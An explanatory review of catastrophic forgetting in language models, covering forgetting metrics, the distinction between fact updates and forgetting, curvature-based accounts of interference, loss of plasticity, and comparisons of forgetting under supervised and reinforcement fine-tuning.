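# Catastrophic forgetting in language-model systems and acceptance criteria that bound regressions

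## What forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier competence caused by learning something new. Researchers first described it in small neural networks around 1990, and it also affects today's language models. For example, a model that a hospital trains further on medical records may get worse at arithmetic or stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers can restrain the training so that it disturbs old abilities less. They can also test each new version and reject it if old performance has fallen by more than a limit fixed in advance. For both approaches, they need to know what counts as a loss and how to measure it.

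### What changes when a system learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. A working system has more to it than weights. Around the model sits a harness: the prompts it receives, the tools it can call, the memory it keeps between sessions and the control code that ties these together. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for agents that learn from their own work, puts both parts into one equation:

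$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness stores, e is the new experience and U is the update procedure. A weight update, which the literature calls parametric learning, changes θ. A text update, which it calls non-parametric learning, leaves θ alone and changes s, for instance by rewriting a prompt, adding a memory or saving a skill (a reusable procedure for some kind of job). A system can do both, but all 17 agent configurations that the CLE Team tested learned through s only.

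Weight updates work by lowering a training loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. In their survey of the field, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the usual form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

T is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If P is 0.5 for every token, the loss is about 0.69; if P is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Pre-training lowers this loss on a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set, typically instructions paired with good responses. A low loss on the new set doesn't show whether the model has kept what it learned earlier.

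Chen and colleagues formally define a task as a set of inputs and correct outputs with its own statistical distribution. Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks, or a stream of experience, while keeping what is useful from before. The aim is a low total loss across all the tasks, though the learner mostly has data from the current one. Chen and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on previous tasks when the model trains on new ones, but they don't specify how large a decline must be to count as catastrophic. A regression, which can be of any size, is a case or a task that the system handled before an update and handles worse after it.

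Forgetting can also make a model less safe, and a developer who tracks only accuracy on the old tasks would miss this. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 randomly drawn harmless instruction examples. The success rate of attacks meant to extract harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

### The first findings

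Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the effect in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve the number two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. Accuracy fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by trial 15.

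This forgetting was catastrophic compared with that of people. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They also forgot the first pairs, but gradually.

A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that with more learning, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and fell, though it should improve in a sound model of memory.

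Both early studies used a strict test, which counted a pattern as forgotten if any of the network's output units strayed too far from the value it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon proposed a less strict test that measures how long the network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that failed the strict test often relearned very quickly, which suggests that much of the old learning was still there. French adds that later work found cases where it was not.

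### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the bookkeeping that later papers adapted. After each task, the experimenter tests the model on all the tasks and enters the scores in a table, the accuracy matrix R. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i. Suppose a model learns three tasks:

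| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70 | 75 | – |
| Task 3 | 60 | 72 | 85 |

The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model learned it. Further down a column, the scores trace what became of that task later. For T tasks, two summary measures are the final average accuracy and backward transfer:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} \qquad\quad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

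The final average is (60 + 72 + 85) / 3 = 72.3. Backward transfer is the average change in score on old tasks since the model learned them. Task 1 fell from 80 to 60 and task 2 from 75 to 72, so backward transfer is (−20 − 3) / 2 = −11.5. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call large negative backward transfer catastrophic forgetting.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prefer to start from the best score a task ever had:

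$$f_j = \max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}$$

This forgetting measure gives 20 points for task 1 and 3 for task 2, so the worst loss is 20. In this example the best scores lie on the diagonal, so the average of the two losses is backward transfer with its sign reversed. The two measures differ when a task improves before it declines. Chaudhry and colleagues give the case of a task that scores 0.7, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as training continues. Their measure gives a loss of 0.3, while backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2 because it ignores the temporary gain.

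Each measure leaves something out. The final average would also be 72.3 for a model that scored 60, 72 and 85 on first learning the three tasks and never lost a point. Backward transfer would also be −11.5 if both old tasks had lost 11.5 points, or if one had lost 33 and the other had gained 10. The worst loss identifies the damaged task, but it doesn't show how many other tasks' scores fell, or whether the 20 points were lost at once or in two steps of 10.

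All of these measures also average over the questions inside a task, so gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Suppose task 2 has 100 questions and its score fell from 75 to 72. The model could have lost as few as three correct answers, or as many as 28 if the update also fixed all 25 that were wrong before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object to this averaging in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* because knowing one US president does not make up for having forgotten another. They compare the model's answers question by question and count separately the share that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the net change in accuracy as 100(G − L)/N points, where L is the number of answers lost and G the number gained out of N, so L cannot be calculated from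 the net change alone.

The studies also use different denominators. Harmon and colleagues divide the number of lost answers by the total number of questions, whereas *Self-Preservation in Language Models* divides it by the number of questions the old model got right. If the old model got about 75 of 100 questions right and 28 of those answers were lost, the first method gives 28% and the second gives 37%.

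Even metrics with the same name can use different formulas. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines backward transfer as the plain average of the entries below the diagonal, which is 67.3 for the table above. It mentions an earlier version that first subtracts the diagonal score from each of those entries, which gives −11. Backward transfer figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

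Sorting scores by age can be more useful for long sequences. *ForgetBench* (2026), which tests models that receive one factual correction after another, plots average accuracy against the number of updates since the model received each fact. The same calculation for the three-task example gives 80 for tasks just learned, 71 after one further update and 60 after two. The benchmark also reports a half-life, the number of updates after which retention first drops to half its starting level, but retention in the example does not fall that far.

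### Lower scores that are not forgetting

A model that does badly at a task it never mastered has not forgotten that task. Poor transfer to new tasks would show up above the diagonal of the matrix, in the cells that the table leaves blank, which would hold the model's score on each task before learning it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use these scores to measure forward transfer as the gain over an untrained network.

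Scores also fall when users start asking harder questions, even if the weights and the harness stay the same. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) require any sound definition to treat forgetting as a property of the learner, not of its environment. Evaluators can check for this by running the old version on the new questions. If it scores as low as the new version, the drop comes from the change in questions rather than a change in the model.

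Measurement noise is harder to dismiss, because it produces apparent regressions on individual questions. Harmon and colleagues point out that two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions will show a quarter of all answers going from right to wrong, though neither model knows anything. They therefore subtract the share of such flips that luck would produce. For questions with k options, and accuracies $a_{pre}$ and $a_{post}$ before and after the update, it is

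$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{pre}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{post})$$

For task 1, with four options and a fall from 80% to 60%, this comes to about 2.7 points, so most of the 20-point loss remains after the correction. (For a fall from 80% to 70%, the paper reports a corrected loss of about 6 points, but its formula gives 8.) The correction assumes that a model that does not know the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after the update are independent, though neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

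Grading also adds errors. When Harmon and colleagues asked plain questions of models specialised for programming, the models sometimes answered and then went on to write code, which made the answers hard to extract. This is a real regression in instruction following, but a grader may record it as lost knowledge of, for example, history.

The last problem that can be mistaken for forgetting is a loss of the ability to learn. Stability is a system's ability to keep old competence, and plasticity is its ability to acquire new competence. A system can lack either. Chaudhry and colleagues call a lack of plasticity intransigence. They measure it by taking a reference model trained on all the data at once and subtracting the continual learner's score on a task it has just learned from the reference model's score on that task. If the reference model scored 90 on task 3, the 85 in the table would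 mean an intransigence of 5 points. In the table, forgetting shows in the entries below the diagonal, while intransigence shows in the entries on it. Heavy protection of old tasks often makes a model forget less but also learn less.

When a model gets worse at an old task, it may have lost the knowledge or may only be failing to use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that in many such drops the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies until it could recall all the facts, then fine-tuned it on new people only. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly and permanently declined. A single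 test during the collapse would have suggested that the facts were erased.

Whether the weights still hold the answer matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repair a model, but less to the definition of forgetting. A user who asks for the fact during the collapse does not get it, so the case is a regression either way.

### The new office-holder

Of the cases that resemble forgetting, deliberate removal or correction of knowledge is the hardest for the definition to handle. A developer may train a model to stop revealing private data or to replace an outdated fact, so the loss of the old answers is intended. *Forgetting before Learning* (2023) gives the example of who is president of the United States, where the answer has to change from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. It considers an update good if it changes the answer to that question and its paraphrases and leaves all other answers unchanged.

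A model that makes this switch and stops giving the old name has not forgotten anything, because it was right before the handover and is right after it. This takes "handling" a question to mean giving the answer that is right at the time of asking, which is the only sensible reading. Scoring the model against an old answer key instead takes "handling" to mean reproducing the answer on file. Every correct update of this kind then counts as a regression, and a developer who relies on the score may reject a good correction.

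The remedy is to sort the questions before testing. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) separates facts that should stay, facts that are out of date and facts that are new. It counts dated statements among the facts that should stay. For example, the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 does not depend on where he plays now. In the office example, the model should give the new name when asked who holds the office today and the old name when asked who held it in the earlier year. If it answers both questions with the new name, it has updated one fact and forgotten another.

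*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) reports an example of that second failure. It describes further training of Google's Gemma-2-9B on facts that change over time, such as a team's head coach or the head of a government. The training included some replay, which is older material mixed in to refresh earlier learning. For facts of this kind that the replay left out, the model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right.

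The opposite failure is keeping an old answer that an update was meant to replace. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after an update with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, a model still gave the outdated answer to 9.81% of reworded questions on one benchmark. The paper's own method reduced this to 1.28%. A measure that rewarded the model for keeping its old answers would wrongly rank LoRA above the paper's method.

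Sanati and colleagues try to define forgetting without any answer key. Let a learner generate its own predictions, train it on them, and compare what it predicts before and after. The data contain nothing that is new to the learner, so if its predictions shift on average, the update procedure has lost information. They call the size of the shift the propensity to forget:

$$\Gamma_k = D(q \,\|\, q_k^*)$$

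where q is the learner's original distribution of predictions, $q_k^*$ the average distribution after k such updates, and D a measure of the distance between them. A learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly has a propensity of zero, however much real evidence changes its beliefs. This captures why a justified change of mind is not forgetting. For managing an actual update it is less help, since it yields the tendency of a learning procedure and not a list of the names a model has lost, and the experiments behind it used small networks on simple problems.

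Scoring changed and unchanged facts separately is cruder, but it works for both weight updates and text updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses this method to compare facts that changed between successive snapshots of a knowledge source with facts that stayed the same. Of the methods that change weights, only GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, avoided a pattern in which scores on stable and changed facts moved in opposite directions. Prompt evolution, which rewrites the prompt but not the weights, adapted well to the changed facts but lost some of the stable ones.

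## Why learning something new damages something old

Training on a new task changes a network's weights to lower the loss on the new data, without accounting for earlier tasks. If the old and new tasks share weights, each step also changes the loss on the old task by an amount that is simple to calculate.

### One training step

Let $L_{old}$ and $L_{new}$ be the losses on the two tasks. The gradient of the new loss, g, is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the length of the step. A Taylor expansion estimates the old loss at the new position from its slope and curvature at the starting point:

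$$L_{old}(\theta-\eta g) \approx L_{old}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{old}^{\top} g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here $\nabla L_{old}$ is the gradient of the old loss, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the old loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

The first-order term in η depends on the directions of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, a step that helps the new task also lowers the old task's loss, but if they point in opposing directions, the step harms the old task. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) treats such opposition as inevitable at some point in training.

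At an optimum of the old task, the old loss has no slope, so the first-order term vanishes. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, prove that for a small enough step the damage is then

$$\Delta L_{old} \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The damage depends on the direction of the step as well as its size. Suppose a model has two weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. With η = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the step has length 0.1. It raises the old loss by 0.5 if it changes only the first weight, but by 0.005 if it changes only the second. A step along the second weight would have to be ten times as long to do the same damage.

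At a minimum of the old loss, the curvature is never negative, so to second order the step can leave the old loss unchanged or raise it, but not lower it. Training on a new task can therefore improve an old one only if the old task's loss was not already at a minimum. But a language model has many old tasks, and Yu and colleagues define the old loss as a weighted average over them. The slope of that average can be zero because the slopes of two tasks cancel. A step may then help one of those tasks and harm the other to first order, even though the average barely changes.

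*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) stresses that the formula holds only near the starting point. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives an exact version for a whole training run, replacing −ηg with the total change in the weights and H with the curvature averaged along the straight line between the old and new weights.

Damage from successive updates can also compound. After the first update, the weights are no longer at the old optimum, and *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) shows that the damage from the next update includes a cross-term with all earlier changes. In the two-weight example, the first step along the first weight adds 0.5 to the damage and a second identical step adds 1.5, for a total of 2.0. An equal step in the opposite direction would instead undo the first step's damage.

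### Why the steps hit sensitive directions

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) argues that a given change in the weights causes less forgetting when the old task's minimum is flatter. It treats the change as random relative to the directions in which the old loss curves. If the change were random, forgetting should be mild, because a trained network usually has millions of weights but very few directions in which the loss curves sharply.

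Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the directions of new-task updates and found that they are far from random. Nearly 10% of the update fell on the 0.06% of directions with the highest old-task curvature, more than 160 times what an even spread would put there. As a result, the update did about a thousand times as much damage to the old task as random changes of the same size. The concentration persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot be the whole explanation.

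They trace the effect to the weights. Training tends to produce weight matrices that pass signals mainly along a few directions. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradient both depend on signals that travel through these matrices, so both are concentrated in the same small set of directions. Their proof covers deep linear networks, which omit the usual non-linear steps. In these networks, the effect is weakest with one layer and grows with depth.

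The same experiments support the assumption that the first-order term is negligible. Early in training on the new task, the second-order estimate tracked the rise in loss on the old task, while the first-order estimate accounted for little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement. However, the experiments used image networks and small tasks. A large language model may not be at an optimum for any particular old task, so the first-order term could matter more.

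Protecting a model therefore requires some knowledge of which directions are sensitive. Elastic weight consolidation builds its penalty from an estimate of this curvature.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain, described the wider problem before the 1989 experiments on addition facts. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (1984), he asks how a system can resist changes in its surroundings that do not affect its success, yet adapt quickly to those that do. He calls this "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". In his example, an adult's coordination of eye and hand when reaching for an object seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when the person puts on prisms that invert the view. If the memory behind this coordination can change that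 fast, something must normally stop it from changing in response to every signal.

Grossberg adds that individual cells cannot distinguish a meaningful signal from noise, so the system as a whole has to make the distinction. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, apply this idea in a design with two subsystems. The first learns categories for familiar inputs. Alone, it would be either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it constantly recoded old ones. The second detects unfamiliar input and resets the first, which can then search for a new category instead of overwriting an existing one.

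A later article, *Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, defines the dilemma as the problem of learning quickly and stably without catastrophic forgetting, and says the brain solves it. Grossberg thus posed the dilemma as a design problem with a solution. The claim that any gain in plasticity must reduce stability is much stronger.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) report in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that many researchers had thought forgetting was inevitable in neural networks. Arguments for this view include that different tasks need incompatible values for the same weights, that a network has limited capacity, and that the old data are usually no longer available.

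**Incompatible answers.** Sometimes two tasks require different outputs for the same input. Suppose the old task requires −1 and the new task +1, and the loss is half the squared error. Switching fully to the new answer raises the old task's loss from 0 to 2. An output of 0 gives each task a loss of 0.5, for a total of 1, which is the lowest total any single output can achieve. Störk calls this remaining loss the distortion floor, and found the same two-to-one ratio in simulated tasks that used exactly the same features.

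When two tasks conflict in this way, the training method only determines which task is left with the higher loss. In another of Störk's simulations, plain training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. A method that blocked all movement in the old task's directions kept that loss near zero but left a loss of 13.94 on the new task.

The conflict disappears if the input shows which task it belongs to, for example when a question about an office-holder includes the year. The impossibility therefore applies only to ambiguous inputs, and a developer can often remove the ambiguity by adding an instruction or a label.

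When the tasks don't conflict, forgetting is a failure of the training procedure. Störk shows that if a network has fully learned the old task, a change in the weights is harmless exactly when it leaves the outputs on the old task's inputs unchanged, however far the weights move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that harmless changes are easier to find in large networks, because many settings of the weights perform equally well and one that suits the new task probably lies near the current one.

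A single network can learn several tasks if it trains on them together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite earlier work in which one network learned several Atari video games from interleaved data. When they trained a network on ten games in separate blocks with plain gradient descent, it never learned to play more than one. On image tasks, they also tried restraining all weights equally, which reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly. When they restrained each weight according to its importance, the network could learn the new task with less forgetting.

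**Limited capacity.** A finite network must eventually run out of room for new tasks. Störk trained a model with 24 features on a stream of tasks that each used two feature directions, which limited its capacity to 12 tasks, and protected every old task completely. Beyond that limit, the old tasks remained intact, but the model could no longer fully fit new ones. Limited capacity explains little of the forgetting in the early experiments or in Atari, which began with the second task.

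Joint training needs the old data, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* that whoever fine-tunes a language model typically doesn't have the original data. But a developer can avoid harmful directions without having every old example. Störk's method stores a summary of the directions the old tasks use, and Wang and colleagues estimate the sensitive ones from a public collection of general text. However, in Störk's analysis, expected forgetting grows with the error in the stored directions, and a general text collection may leave out the specialised skill that a particular user needs.

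### Four limiting cases

Developers can avoid interference between weight updates altogether, but only by accepting some other drawback. The simplest method is to freeze the weights, which also stops the model from learning through weight updates. Text updates can still interfere with one another. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe freezing before release as normal practice for large language models.

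A developer can discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues call this the most common way to add substantial new data. It avoids the forgetting caused by training on old data and then on new data, but it requires the old data, and each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

A third option is to freeze the base model, train a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each task, and have a router choose the adapter for each input. New training then cannot damage an old adapter. The router still has to recognise the task, so an ambiguous input leads to a routing error, which the user still experiences as a regression. Storage also grows with every task, and separation prevents useful transfer between tasks. Störk found that when training data were limited, sufficiently similar tasks did better with shared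 weights than with separate ones.

The trade-off is sharpest when one shared network learns tasks in sequence without the old data. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to adapt the same language model separately to each of eight tasks, then tested every resulting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop in GSM8K performance differed markedly between tasks. A stricter method, which changes the strength of a layer's existing transformations but not their directions, preserved performance much more consistently but learned the new tasks less well. Their own method, which lets only selected directions change, preserved general abilities better than existing methods across four model families and still learned the new tasks well. These results fit the curvature formula, in which the damage depends on where the weights move.

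The trade-off is therefore unavoidable when an ambiguous input needs incompatible answers, or when a network of fixed size has no spare capacity. In other cases, a system can in principle learn a new skill and keep the old one if its developer can provide the necessary data, storage or computation, or can identify well enough the update directions that do not harm the old skill.

### Loss of plasticity

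A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, to make a long sequence of tasks such as telling cats from houses. They tested the network on each task right after training it on that task, so forgetting could not affect the score. Accuracy on early tasks was as high as 88%. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the standard way did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

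In a second experiment, they added image classes five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. At first this network beat one trained from scratch on the same classes. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Neither experiment penalised changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, so protecting those weights can't explain the loss of plasticity. A network can be bad at both keeping old skills and learning new ones, which is easy to miss if the two are treated as a simple trade-off.

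Many units in these networks had become dormant, or almost never active. A penalty on large weights reduced the problem, but the most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random starting values. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

Until recently, it was unclear whether language models suffer from plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest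 slowed from the first cycle on, while the 83-million-parameter model learned faster until the seventh.

They fitted the onset of the decline, T, counted in turns of 5 billion tokens, to the number of parameters P:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

Doubling a model's size delays the onset of the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so scale postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset after about 9 trillion tokens, though that is a long extrapolation from 314 million. The measured effects were also small. The largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before its decline began.

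Models can lose plasticity even without sudden changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three still lost plasticity, though the 27-million-parameter model lost it more slowly than when the languages were rotated. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds that the loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

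The cause of the decline in learning remains unsettled. *FIRE* (2026) lists dormant units, growing weights and a loss of variety in what the units represent among the proposed indicators. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of their measures, including dormant units and weight size, tracked the decline in every model. In the 12-million-parameter model, for example, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though the share of dormant units had stopped rising.

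*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes a network that can no longer fit new training data from one that fits the data but does badly on unseen examples. It also points to weight growth as a partly reversible cause of the lost ability to learn. As weights grow, a training step of the same size changes them proportionally less, and raising the effective learning rate again can restore some of that ability. But the formula for a single training step implies that larger steps also do more damage to old tasks, unless they avoid the directions to which those tasks are sensitive.

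## How much language models forget when their weights are updated

After a weight update, a language model may lose almost none of an old skill or more than half of it. The largest losses occur in experiments that fine-tune a model on a series of narrow tasks, while released models usually show smaller losses. Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but forgetting can still occur.

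### Losses in sequential fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies the answers and trains the model to reproduce them. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about images in turn. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, took a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, through five more recent tasks, such as navigation and reading financial charts. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, taught a model to shop in a simulated online store and then to do chores in a simulated home. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a mathematics model further on programming. None of these runs mixed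 in old examples, and each lost a large part of an earlier skill:

| Study | Old skill | Later training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Science questions | Other image tasks | 95.2 | 76.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | Average of five tasks | Rest of the sequence | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | Online shopping | Household chores | 64.3 | 29.4 |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Mathematics | Programming | 73.0 | 42.3 |

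In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the model averaged about 35% on the five tasks before any fine-tuning, so when it fell from its peak to 40.3%, it had lost most but not all of what it gained. It also lost some of its older abilities, with its average on eleven tests outside the sequence falling from 59.5% to 44.9%.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that twenty leading models lost about 28 to 47 points on programming. These figures are not reliable evidence. Ten of the models are closed, and the paper describes their weights as inaccessible without explaining how anyone outside the companies could have trained them. It also specifies a learning rate that is both constant and decaying, and some of its references are garbled.

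### Losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 post-trained models, most of them widely used, with the versions they were trained from. They used 12 public benchmarks, split into almost 100 parts, and counted lost answers question by question, applying their correction for guessing. They call a loss below 10% low, one between 10% and 20% moderate, and anything larger high. Most of the losses were low or moderate.

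Further pre-training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate losses across all subjects. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused similar losses overall, with larger losses in culture and general knowledge and clear gains in mathematics. Training a base model on worked reasoning caused little loss in most subjects but a high loss in culture. Training an instruction-tuned model on a small dataset of worked reasoning caused very little forgetting. Larger models generally forgot less.

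Training data probably explain more of the disagreement than the choice of models, which explains little because both kinds of study include Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in the OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broad mix of subjects, but consistently high forgetting in the OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on narrower data. The sequential experiments resemble the OpenCodeReasoner case because each stage contains a single task. Still, no single factor accounted for all the results among models trained on large reasoning datasets.

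The studies also differ in which old abilities they test. Those of released models measure how well general knowledge from pre-training survives one further stage of training, while the sequential experiments often measure how well a newly learned skill survives several. Developers are also less likely to release a model that an update has badly damaged. The milder results therefore reflect what competent developers achieve, and a company that fine-tunes a model on its own narrow data may do worse.

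Part of the disagreement is about labels. In their survey of earlier work, Harmon and colleagues rate forgetting as high in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning*, which found a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But 10% is on the line between low and moderate by the thresholds they apply to their own results. The measures also differ, because gains don't offset losses in the question-by-question count. Even "moderate" forgetting can be serious for someone who relies on the affected answers.

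### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, the most common method in these studies, samples several answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. Researchers call this training on-policy because the current version of the model generates the data.

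The learning rate alone can change how much a model forgets, so a fair comparison of training methods has to vary it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models under different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss.

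Lai and colleagues report a similar contrast, but with a weaker design. On MMMU, a general test of reasoning about images, their model fell from 52.1% to 40.1% after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 54.2% after reinforcement learning. However, the learning rate was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, which may account for part of the gap. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that cutting the supervised fine-tuning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data.

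The size of the advantage also depends on the tasks. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, success at online shopping was 65.0% after the model learned household chores through GRPO, compared with 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The model also learned the chores better through GRPO. When it learned shopping after chores instead, supervised fine-tuning reduced success at chores only from 74.4% to 69.3%, and GRPO left it at 74.2%.

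In two sets of experiments, reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from training on the model's own current answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's correct answers, sampled afresh as training proceeded, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its answers from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that a single batch of correct answers from the starting model was not enough to reduce forgetting substantially. Generating a new batch at the start of each pass over the data was enough, and it took less computation than full reinforcement learning.

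One explanation for the result comes from a small simulation in which a model's answers form peaks of probability. If the model has one peak, supervised fine-tuning retains slightly more of the old behaviour than reinforcement learning, because it stretches the peak instead of moving it. If the old and new behaviours have separate peaks, supervised fine-tuning takes probability away from the old peak, while reinforcement learning mostly moves the new one. A large language model is probably closer to the second case, because it can already do many different things.

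*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If supervised fine-tuning uses only new examples, its ideal end point gives the old behaviour zero probability. If some of the training examples are old, the old behaviour keeps a probability equal to their share, so 10% replay preserves 10%. The paper's result for reinforcement learning is more favourable, but it assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour.

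Reinforcement learning can still cause heavy forgetting. The model that Luo and colleagues trained with GRPO averaged 59.3% on the five tasks just after learning each one and 48.5% at the end. That loss of about 11 points is half the loss from supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments understated forgetting by using old datasets. The datasets Lai and colleagues used appeared two to seven years before the model, so its pre-training may already have covered similar material.

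Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two methods in released models and so report them together. This is not a controlled test, because those models also differ in their data and starting points. But it suggests that other choices in a training pipeline can matter more than which of the two methods is used.

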